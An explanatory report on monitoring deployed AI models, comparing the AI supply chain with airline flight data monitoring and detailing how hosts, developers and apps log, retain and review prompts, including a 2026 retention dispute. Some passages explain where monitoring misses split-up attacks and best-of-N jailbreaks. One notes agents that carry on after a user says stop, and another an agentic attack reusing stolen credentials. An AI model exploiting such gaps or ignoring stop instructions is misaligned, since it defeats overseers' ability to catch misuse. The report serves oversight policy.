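# Monitoring gaps when AI models run as open weights or through third-party deployers

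## Flight data monitoring and the AI supply chain

Post-deployment monitoring measures how much people use an AI system after its release, what they use it for, and how often it goes wrong. Developers, the companies that train models, test them before release, but mostly in controlled conditions, and the same model can give different answers to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore treats monitoring in use as a necessary complement to testing. Whether anyone can monitor a model depends on who holds the records of its use. Those records end up in different places when the developer runs the model on its own servers, lets a cloud company run it, or publishes it for anyone to download.

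Commercial aviation is a useful comparison because manufacturers also hand their aircraft over to other companies to operate. Airlines routinely review recorder data from ordinary flights to find problems before they cause accidents.

### How an airline monitors its flights

Flight data monitoring, known in the United States as flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), is the routine, non-punitive analysis of data from everyday flights. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025), a guide for airlines, describes a typical system. Sensors around the aircraft measure values such as speed, height, flap position and engine thrust. An acquisition unit collects the readings and sends them to two recorders. One is the crash-protected flight data recorder, or "black box". The other is the quick access recorder, which does not have to survive a crash but usually holds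 more data, retrieved by removable memory card or wireless link. Some quick access recorders hold over 2,000 different measurements, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004).

In 2004 airlines collected the memory cards every 3 to 20 days; many now download the data wirelessly. Software in the airline's safety office converts the raw binary into feet, knots and degrees, and checks for faulty sensors. It then looks for exceedances, which are departures from limits the airline has set. An airline might flag every roll beyond 45 degrees, with a more serious grade from 60 degrees, or every descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. Analysts check the flags because some of the flagged events are harmless. For example, the software flags an aircraft that sidesteps to a parallel runway as if it had strayed badly off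 its approach.

Flags alone would miss a slow drift towards the limit, so the software also takes a set of standard measurements from every flight, including uneventful ones, such as the highest airspeed on final approach or the distance down the runway at touchdown. This gives the airline a denominator, the total amount of use by which it divides the number of failures to get a rate. Six hard landings would be alarming in a hundred flights but might not be in a hundred thousand. The FAA reports that aggregates of these measurements do more to reveal the root causes of systemic problems than detailed data from a single flight. For example, an analyst can compare the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet across airports and aircraft types to see whether steep descents are concentrated at one airport or in one type of aircraft.

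The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department gives an example of the whole loop. An airline reviewing its go-arounds (landings that the crew breaks off to climb away) found one in which the crew raised the landing gear more than 30 seconds after selecting the flaps. It added go-arounds to the next round of simulator checks, which showed how easily a crew forgets the gear when the pilot who isn't flying fails to call "positive climb". After a fix of this kind, the airline keeps measuring, partly to see whether the risk has moved elsewhere.

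Pilots have an obvious reason to dislike flight data monitoring. In the American programmes, the software hides the crew's identity, and only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, can link a flight to its crew.

### Where monitoring is mandatory

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets the worldwide standard for flight data monitoring in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention. Airlines must run a flight data analysis programme for aeroplanes with a certified take-off mass above 27,000 kg, a class that includes every Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. ICAO's *Amendment 49 to Annex 6 Part I Related to FDAP* (2024) extended this duty to aeroplanes above 15,000 kg with more than 19 passenger seats, if they receive their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2027. A regional safety group for the Americas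 had made the cost-benefit case for the change in 2017.

In the UK, the CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* keeps the 27,000 kg limit and requires a non-punitive programme. Under the CAA's guidance, *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the duty applies to each individual aircraft in scope, so an airline cannot monitor only a convenient subset. An airline may pay another firm to do the analysis. The airline still has overall responsibility, according to a note to Annex 6 reproduced in *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)* on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference.

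ICAO standards bind a state unless it notifies the organisation that its own rules differ. In the United States the programme is still voluntary, according to the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which counts 57 air carriers with existing programmes and expects 12 new ones. As an incentive, the FAA offers carriers protection against the use of their data in enforcement. To get it, a carrier must first have its programme approved and then review its trends with the agency at least once a quarter, as the FAA's *Supporting Statement A* explains. Incentives can therefore get airlines to look at their data without a legal duty. But whether the programme is mandatory or voluntary, an airline known to the regulator has the recorder.

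### What the aircraft maker sees

The maker of the aircraft has no automatic right to any of this. In October 2024 the airlines' trade association, IATA (2024), agreed five principles with Airbus, Embraer and Rolls-Royce. Anyone who wants to extract operational data from an aircraft needs the airline's written consent, and the airline chooses whom to share them with. The traffic is not wholly at the airline's pleasure, though. Under 

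Under the IATA's *Statement of Principles and Best Practices Regarding Aircraft Operational Data (AOD)*, airlines have a responsibility to give manufacturers data for improving safety. They can choose whether to share data for improving reliability. All sharing is subject to regulation and to the contract between the airline and the manufacturer.

Makers therefore bargain with airlines for data. Airbus' *Unleashing the power of data* (2018) describes how airlines use the core of Skywise, the company's data platform, for free in exchange for sharing operational data about their Airbus aircraft. According to Sutter's Airbus slides, *Skywise*, each airline also has a private folder that Airbus cannot open, and the airline can turn off access at any point. Engine makers commonly supply the programs that monitor their engines, and those programs send data to the makers' own databases.

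An AI developer corresponds to Airbus here, not to the airline. When it runs its own model, it is better placed than Airbus to monitor use, because users' requests arrive on its own servers. When someone else runs the model, the developer may have no bargain comparable to Airbus's.

### From developer to end user

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. To use the model, someone has to load the weights onto a computer and run them. The organisation whose servers do this is the host. Other programs usually send requests to a hosted model and receive its replies through an API (application programming interface). An application developer, a company that builds a product on top of someone else's model, can work entirely through the API. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that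 such a developer needs no insight into the model's inner workings. The host receives the text of each request but may not know the circumstances in which somebody acts on the answer.

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI application in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank, and the end user is the person who operates the application. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" in much the same sense but calls the developer of an AI system its "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts the model. It also adds a "recipient" at the far end, someone who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it, such as a rejected job applicant.

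Companies in the middle of the supply chain often change the model. Fine-tuning, for example, creates a derivative of a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task or style. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes intermediaries that process data, fine-tune models or monitor them for others, and each can lengthen the chain.

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The weights are numbers, not a program, so they cannot send data themselves. Any telemetry, meaning usage or fault data that software automatically sends to another party, has to come from the software used with the weights.

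*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples of how companies divide these roles. The models in the examples are old, but the arrangements are easy to recognise.

| Example | Developer | Host | Application developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Duolingo Max, a language-learning app | OpenAI | OpenAI | Duolingo |
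| Mistral Large on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Mistral | Microsoft | Microsoft's customers |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | For example Meta | The application developer, on a cloud company's machines | The same company |
| Open-weight model on private hardware | For example Meta | Whoever owns the machine | Often the same person or company |

With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both manufacturer and airline. With Duolingo Max, Duolingo receives what the learner types, and OpenAI also receives it to produce the answer. But a host that receives data may not be free to examine it. Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from the host, though hosts might still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial reasons. Some customers arrange zero data retention, under which the host keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.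 In the Azure case, requests go to Microsoft, and Mistral depends on what Microsoft passes on.

Models are hardest to monitor when they run on private hardware, because the hosts would be "diffuse, small actors" and collecting data from them at scale would be difficult. When a large cloud company hosts an open-weight model, however, one organisation still handles a great many requests. Where a model runs therefore matters for monitoring at least as much as whether its weights are public.

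Knowledge of risk is spread along the same chain. A developer understands its model's limitations and known failures but, as Reed and colleagues argue, does not know how people will use it. The bank that uses the model knows what it is using it for but may not know about those failures. Commercial confidentiality stops companies from sharing some of this knowledge. Other risks arise only when components from different companies are combined, so nobody had knowledge of them to share.

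### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information one could gather after a model's release into three categories, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses.

Information on *model integration and usage* covers which applications contain a model, which industries adopt it and how much they use it. Hosts usually hold this information. Useful figures would include the volume of requests in total, by sector and by region, and the minutes of downtime each month. Much of this is commercially sensitive because competitors can use it to find gaps in the market.

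*Application usage* information describes what happens inside a particular product, and the application developer usually has it. It includes whether a request is part of screening CVs or something like therapy, and whether the model can browse the web or use other tools. Anonymous chat logs, shared with users' consent, would show much more, including whether users rely on the model too heavily. They also carry the greatest privacy risk, and people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who don't.

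*Impact and incident* information covers harm, near-misses and wider effects on society. It often has to come from outside the companies, through incident reports, surveys of affected people or economic statistics. Companies hold some of it, such as counts of refused requests and closed accounts, but having to publish those counts gives them a reason to detect less misuse.

Incident reports, application records and integration data are most useful when linked. Suppose that several employers' recruitment tools reject applicants with certain names. An incident report may reveal one case. Application records could show whether the tool treats other applicants the same way, and integration data could show that many employers rely on the same model, so their tools may share the same bias. In aviation, the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department expects a heavy landing to produce a crew report, an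 event in the flight data and an airworthiness report, and advises airlines to link the three. An airline can do that within one company, but the corresponding AI records may be held by a hospital, a software firm and a cloud provider, none of which has any particular reason to share them with the others.

### What AI lacks beyond developer access

Flight data monitoring works even though aircraft makers have no automatic access to the data. AI developers would learn something from seeing more of how their models are used, but the AI supply chain lacks three other things.

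The first is a known operator who must record. IATA's principles define an airline operator as a body with an Air Operator's Certificate, so there is always an identifiable body to hold responsible. Nobody needs a certificate to run an open-weight model. Even when a model is hosted and all the companies are known, it is unclear whether the host, the application developer or the deployer should monitor it. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, list "who monitors?" as an open question. In aviation, Annex 6 leaves the airline responsible even when another firm does the monitoring.

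Agreement on what to measure is also lacking. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." In aviation, each American airline chooses its own trigger events, but the core events are fairly standard across airlines, and a roll of 45 degrees is the same thing in any aircraft. There is no comparable unit for a bad answer from an AI model, and what counts as a failure in a therapy app may be harmless in a tool for drafting advertisements. Participants complained that metrics which differ from one use to the next make it hard to build common monitoring tools.

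Airlines have programmes that combine their data across companies, and the Hong Kong guide suggests that small operators pool their analysis with similar ones. For AI, Rao and colleagues find an immature system of information sharing and cite earlier work on the lack of a central body to receive reports of flaws. They note that a developer does not know how its model is used unless a deployer monitors that use, or learns of it from a customer, and passes the information back. A central body alone would not solve this. If one hospital counts wrong answers, another counts complaints and a third keeps no record, adding their figures together gives no failure rate for the model they share.

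## Who records what when a model is used through an app or a cloud service

Suppose a lawyer asks a legal research app whether a clause in a supply contract is enforceable. The app uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not publish). The app company pays for access through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from many developers. The law firm, the app company, AWS and Anthropic are all involved in the exchange, and Anthropic learns the least about it.

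### One question on Amazon Bedrock

The lawyer logs in to the app, so the app company knows who is asking. Its software then builds a request from the lawyer's question, standing instructions about how to answer, and perhaps the relevant pages of the contract. It sends the request to Bedrock with the app company's own AWS credentials, so AWS can tell which company is calling but not which lawyer, unless the lawyer's name is in the text.

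Bedrock runs the model in a Model Deployment Account. AWS's *Data protection* explains that each model developer has one such account in each region, but the Bedrock team owns and operates it. When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the software that runs it to the account. The developer cannot enter the account, so it has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* also says that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model. Anthropic presents this as an advantage for companies with sensitive applications, and it probably is one for a law firm with a duty of confidentiality.

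The model may need to look up case law before it answers. To do this, it writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and the search terms. Other software runs the search and returns the results to the model in a further request. On Bedrock, the app company has to supply that software because Anthropic's own tools for searching the web, fetching pages and running code do not work there. The app company therefore has every tool call and result. AWS processes the same text, and the case-law database receives the search terms.

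The answer goes back through Bedrock to the app and on to the lawyer, who may rewrite it, ignore it or rely on it in advice to a client. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the lawyer, the client and possibly a court will find out, perhaps years later, but the app company will learn of it only if someone complains.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock does not retain prompts or answers for Opus 4.8, whichever retention setting the customer chooses. The app company can keep its own logs with AWS's logging services, and Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of logs. If the app company ignores the recommendation, the only remaining copy of the exchange may be in the lawyer's files.

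AWS has offered developers one narrow view of this traffic. An April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers, programs that label what users type and what models answer with a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS reserved the right to share "anonymized classifier metrics" with developers, though not the text itself. The version online in November does not mention the metrics, so it is unclear whether AWS still shares them. Even if it does, Anthropic could see at most a change such as flags for violent content doubling in a month, not its cause. The metrics would also leave out a confident but wrong answer about contract law, because that isn't abuse.

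Anthropic probably also learns about the heaviest users. A Bedrock customer can request up to 5 million input tokens (fragments of words) a minute "without additional Anthropic approval", which implies that customers who want more need its approval.

### The same question by other routes

If the lawyer types the question into Claude's own app, Anthropic is the model's developer, its host and the application developer. It has the lawyer's account details, the question, the answer and the calls to any tools that run on its servers. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to 5 years.

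Anthropic also keeps thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for 5 years. This feedback is one of the few ways a developer learns directly whether an answer was good. But a lawyer who presses thumbs-down has usually noticed the mistake already, so the feedback is likely to miss the most damaging errors.

The app company could also send its requests straight to the developer's API. The developer then receives the text but knows only the app company as its customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that apps attach a "safety identifier", a hashed (irreversibly scrambled) username or email address, to each request. This lets OpenAI tell one user's requests from another's without learning who they are. The identifier is optional and does not carry over from one API or session to another. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a beta feature that lets an app company state an end customer's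 country, account status and hashed email address, though Anthropic does not verify these details.

Some apps go through a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many different models. OpenRouter stores the number of tokens, the response time and similar metadata for every request. It also categorizes a small sample of prompts for its reports and model rankings. If the router uses its own account with the developer, the router is the developer's customer, rather than the app or the lawyer using it. Vercel's router lets apps pass along an end-user identifier. A router can also forward a request to a cloud host instead of the developer, in which case the developer may receive nothing.

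| Route | Who can identify the user | Who receives the prompt and answer | Who sees the tool calls | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal app on Bedrock | Law firm, app company | App company, AWS | App company, AWS, the service called | Lawyer, client; app company if told |
| Developer's own chat app | Developer | Developer | Developer, any outside service called | User; developer if told |
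| Legal app on the developer's API | Law firm, app company; developer may get a hashed identifier | App company, developer | App company, developer, the service called | Lawyer, client; app company if told |
| Legal app through a router | Law firm, app company; others may get a hashed identifier | App company, router, whoever hosts the model | App company, router, host, the service called | Lawyer, client; app company if told |

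The last column hardly changes. A developer that hosts the model itself gets much more text, but it still relies on others to report what happened afterwards.

### One cloud bill, different access

When a customer pays for a model through a cloud company, either that company or the model's developer may hold the prompts and answers. AWS customers can buy Claude through Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, or through Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. On the latter, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and answers, while AWS handles billing and identity data. Google Cloud also has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

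In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, a developer's access to conversations depends on who operates its model. Microsoft hosts the models it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, and states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI or the other developers. Anthropic operates the Claude service in Foundry itself, even when it runs on Microsoft's Azure machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In that arrangement, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review it, while safety classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. A hospital that uses both OpenAI and Claude models in Foundry could therefore pay for them on one Azure bill, even though Anthropic can review its flagged Claude conversations and OpenAI has no access to its conversations.

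Running a model in a customer's cloud does not technically prevent its developer from monitoring it. Anthropic sells Claude on AWS both with and without Anthropic having access to the text, and customers choose. Those with the most sensitive work have the strongest reason to choose the version without access. If they do, the traffic that reaches Anthropic is not a representative sample of its customers' work.

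### How long hosts keep prompts and answers

For business customers in late 2026, the most common retention limit is 30 days. OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API and normally keeps them for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. Some features store text for longer because they need it to work. For instance, OpenAI's feature for saved conversations keeps each conversation until the customer deletes it.

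Anthropic deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, it can keep the text for up to 2 years and the classifier scores for up to 7 years. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except content sent to its most capable models. Both statements can be true if 30 days is only an upper limit, but a customer could not tell from them how long an ordinary prompt stays on Anthropic's servers.

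Google Cloud logs prompts more selectively for most of Google's own models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. It may log a customer's prompts if a classifier finds suspicious activity that needs investigation. It keeps those prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. This applies only to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a separate Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

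Microsoft's system looks for signs of repeated abuse in the traffic to Azure Direct Models and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Software, including language models, reviews the sample first, and authorised Microsoft employees can follow up. Microsoft's privacy documentation gives no retention period. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's help forum, gives a period of up to 30 days for OpenAI's models.

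On Bedrock, what AWS keeps depends on the model. It keeps nothing for Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's closed models, it stores classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. AWS employees review text only for models whose developers require human review, and most developers do not.

| Service | What the host normally keeps | Who may read it | What changes under zero data retention |
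|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI leaves the text out of its logs |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and answers for no more than 30 days; flagged text up to 2 years | Anthropic | Anthropic stores no text after it returns the answer, unless its systems flag it |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for some models; flagged text up to 30 days for OpenAI's closed models | Automated systems; AWS staff for a few models | AWS stores nothing and blocks requests to models that require storage |
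| Google Agent Platform, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Google stores nothing if the customer is exempt from logging and avoids certain features |
| Microsoft Foundry, Azure Direct Models | Samples of suspicious traffic, up to 30 days according to Singh | Authorised Microsoft staff | Under "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft stores no text for human review |

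The most capable models have stricter terms, under which hosts generally keep all prompts and answers for 30 days.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention (ZDR) takes more effort to get on some services than on others. OpenAI and Anthropic have to approve each customer, and Microsoft has to approve the use of its nearest equivalent. Bedrock customers can choose the setting themselves for any model that allows it. Google's customers have to take several steps, which are listed in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. These include turning off a cache that can store data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours. They must also avoid the feature that bases answers on Google Search, because Google keeps the search queries for up to 3 days and offers no way to turn this off.

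Providers still keep some data from customers with ZDR. Anthropic's API lets these customers use features that need storage, such as file uploads or code execution, and Anthropic keeps the data under the rules for that feature. Even under ZDR, OpenAI retains an image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material.

Under ZDR, the host can still check each prompt with a classifier while processing it to produce an answer. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for ZDR customers. With those results and a count of requests, it could work out what share of a customer's traffic its systems flag. But if someone discovers a new kind of failure in March, Anthropic cannot search a ZDR customer's February conversations for earlier cases.

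Patterns across several conversations are also hard to catch. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for ZDR customers look at each interaction separately, so they can miss a user who repeatedly tests the safeguards, several accounts working together, or an AI agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop. OpenAI proposes a remedy called Private Safety Processing, in which the text stays on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and if they find a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI the conversation.

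In August 2026 OpenAI was still testing this with early customers. If it works, it weakens the argument that a developer must hold its customers' text to supervise them. But it would not help much with the lawyer's problem, because OpenAI designed it to find misuse and agents that exceed their authority.

Companies keep nearly all the records in the table to catch customers who break the rules, and Google's terms allow it to use logged prompts only for that purpose. A lawyer who receives an invented court case from a model has broken no rule, so a system that stores only suspicious traffic may not record the mistake. Such a system also lacks data on ordinary use, which airlines collect by measuring uneventful flights too. It can help count violations, but it is a poor source for the rate of ordinary mistakes.

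### Missing text and missing context

Anthropic does not have the text of prompts and answers on Bedrock, while on its own API it has the text but often cannot tell what an answer was for or what happened next. These gaps need different remedies, though people tend to discuss both as a lack of "visibility". Even if AWS gave Anthropic every Bedrock log, Anthropic would still not know what happened after someone used an answer, such as whether a lawyer's client lost the case.

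Suppose someone asks how to move a company's assets into a new business before its creditors can claim them. An insolvency lawyer trying to undo such a transfer and a dishonest director planning one could send the same prompt. The app company may know that it sells only to law firms, but the model's developer may have no way of knowing this unless the app's instructions include it, and those instructions can be false.

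The outcome is even harder to see. Suppose the model cites a court case that does not exist. A developer that has the text could find the error by checking the citation against a database. But its logs would not show whether the lawyer looked up the case and lost only a few minutes, or cited it in court, which could do far more harm. The link that Stein and colleagues want between records of use and records of harm is missing.

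Software development is a partial exception. When an AI agent writes code and runs the tests, the results go back to the model as text, so whoever hosts the model receives them too. Test results do not show whether the program will fail a year later, but they are much better evidence of how the model performed than anything model developers get when a model gives legal or medical advice. Model developers therefore probably know more about their models' failures in coding than in work where a mistake can hurt someone.

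Hosts already label each request with an identifier so that their support staff can find it. Claude in Foundry returns two identifiers, which help Anthropic and Microsoft find the same request in both companies' systems. If the app had saved the identifier, a law firm that discovered a bad answer could, in principle, include it in a report, and the developer could then connect the harm to the exact prompt and model. Under ZDR, however, the identifier would lead to a request whose text was no longer stored, so the firm or the app company would have to supply its own copy.

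### How developers study the traffic they have

Developers also study ordinary use, but they need to learn from millions of private conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's main method is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model first summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, under instructions to leave out personal details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader groups, so an analyst can move from a general topic such as legal work to a narrower one such as reviewing contracts.

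Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts, since a small cluster might describe one identifiable person. A model then checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were already known, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Real conversations are messier, so the test is better evidence that the method works than of how accurate it is in practice.

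Clio's minimum cluster size can exclude rare failures. If a model invents the same court case for three lawyers, three conversations may be too few to meet the minimum. Clio is more useful for measuring what large numbers of people do with Claude.

Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work. The reports match conversations to a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The first report, in February 2025, covered only the free and Pro versions of Claude's own app. In September 2025 Anthropic added a sample of traffic from its API. Customers delegated whole tasks to the model in 77% of that traffic, compared with about half of the conversations in the app. The app data alone would therefore have understated how often Claude worked with little human involvement. Bedrock traffic might differ again, but Anthropic can't include it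 because it doesn't have the text.

OpenAI's largest published study has a similar limit. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to label messages after software had removed personal details, so that no researcher had to read them. To compare use across occupations, they matched accounts to employment data in a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. They found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. But the study covered only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, leaving out business subscriptions and the API, where one would expect most use to be for work. It also excluded minors, deleted chats and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

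These studies also depend on the developer's choice of questions. In August 2026 Anthropic tried a more open arrangement. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Outside researchers may ask questions that a developer would not think of or would rather not ask. They still cannot recover the Bedrock conversations, because Anthropic does not have them.

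## Contracts that let a developer check customers' use

Checking each exchange and then deleting it works badly against someone who splits a harmful job into ordinary-looking requests. Suppose an intruder who wants to steal data from a company asks a model in one session which services are running on a network, in another how to test a login page for a common flaw, and in a third how to sort a file of passwords. A security tester hired by the company might make all of these requests. They look suspicious only when someone reads them together, and under zero data retention the host has deleted the first before the third arrives.

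Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt in the hope that one will get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A classifier that checks each version separately may miss the attack, but hundreds of near-copies from the same account are easy to recognise. Larger operations also spread over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

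Sometimes the stolen credentials belong to the developer's own customers. If a thief uses an accountancy firm's API key, each request may look ordinary on its own, even though the account has switched from sending invoices to sending code for breaking into servers. Nobody can notice that switch without a record of what the firm normally sends.

By this argument, someone has to keep the text for a while, but not necessarily the developer. Most of the dispute between developers and their customers in 2026 was about whether the developer had to keep it.

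### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in cyber security and biology, and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Both are Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models that are a large step up in capability and would be more dangerous if misused. Anthropic decides which models qualify. By November, its *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

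For these models, Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. The rule changed nothing for business customers on ordinary terms or for users of Claude's consumer apps, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It affected customers who had arranged zero data retention, probably including many of those with the most confidential work.

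These customers could keep zero data retention for older models, but only in workspaces (subdivisions of a customer's account) that cannot reach a Covered Model. In Microsoft Foundry, the restriction applies to the whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention has to open a second subscription to use Fable.

On Anthropic's own platform, automated systems check the stored text. Staff cannot read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as when the automated systems have flagged a conversation. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company says that it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission, and that training was not the reason for the rule.

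### Who reads the text on Amazon Bedrock

The rule seemed to change the most on Bedrock, where Anthropic had never had access to customers' text. AWS implemented it through a data retention setting, which a customer chooses for its whole account in one region or for a single project. Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock refuses the request if the customer's setting is below it.

In June, Fable 5 worked only with the setting `provider_data_share`. In its launch post on 9 June, AWS warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS also wrote in its technical documentation that month that prompts and answers "are shared with Anthropic" and retained for up to 30 days. But Anthropic, on a page about the rule written before it took effect, had told Bedrock customers that "retained data stays in AWS".

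Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, noticed the contradiction in the week of the launch. Farris suggested that both statements could be true if the text was stored on AWS's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. That would fit Anthropic's wording but seems hard to reconcile with AWS's warning about its boundary. Farris complained that neither company had given a clear written answer.

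Customers had little time to find out, because on 12 June AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all access to both models, citing a US export control directive (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

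AWS has since changed the setting. In a 7 September post about Fable 5.1, it introduced `aws_review`, under which the text stays inside AWS's boundary and AWS staff carry out the human review. In its current documentation for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS describes `provider_data_share` as a legacy setting. Customers who chose it in June can leave it in place, but AWS says Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". That statement does not cover the summer, so a company that sent Fable 5 a confidential contract on 10 June cannot tell from these documents whether anyone at Anthropic could read it.

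Some smaller points remain unclear. Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum, while AWS promises to keep the text for up to 30 days. AWS's abuse detection documentation limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its data retention page allows review of any request to Fable. A bank's lawyers would want to know which page applies, since AWS staff probably read very little under the first and the second sets no such limit.

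According to the June documentation, when Fable 5's classifier turned down a request, the customer could have the older Opus 4.8 answer it instead, and AWS would neither keep nor share that answer. The safety logs could therefore lack the answers to the prompts most likely to be part of an attack. Opus 4.8 is a weaker model, which limits the danger, but an investigator reconstructing an attack would still want to see its answers.

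Under AWS's review arrangement, Anthropic sets a condition and AWS carries it out. This gives Anthropic some assurance that someone is watching for misuse, but Anthropic learns little about how Bedrock customers use its model. AWS could describe a new jailbreak to Anthropic without sharing any customer's text, but AWS's documentation sets out no procedure for doing so.

### Why regulated customers objected

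Many companies had chosen Bedrock because developers could not see their data there. Farris wrote that without this guarantee Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". InfoQ quoted a German Reddit user who called the new terms a "deal breaker" and expected many other European companies to agree.

Part of the trouble was contractual, because Anthropic becomes a sub-processor if it can read the text. A sub-processor is a company that handles personal data for another company that is itself handling the data for someone else. A software company that serves hospitals through Bedrock would have to add Anthropic to its list of sub-processors, amend its data processing agreements and review its legal basis for each use. US health organisations also need a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles patient data for them. One commenter had such an agreement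 with AWS and asked whether they could even get one with Anthropic through Bedrock.

Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, the US law under which American authorities can demand data from American companies. AWS is an American company too, which weakens this objection. Under zero data retention, neither company would have had last week's prompts to hand over, but since June there has been data to demand. Moving the review from Anthropic to AWS therefore doesn't help a European customer who is worried about the CLOUD Act.

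Some customers worry about human review because they work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers accepted that a person should check the flags but wanted that person to be one of their own staff, who already have the training and clearance. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* likewise treats control of the data and responsibility for monitoring it as more important than the 30-day retention period.

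Anthropic's response is better evidence of widespread opposition to the rule than a few Reddit comments. The company acknowledged that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention, and it announced a replacement for the rule less than three months after it took effect.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

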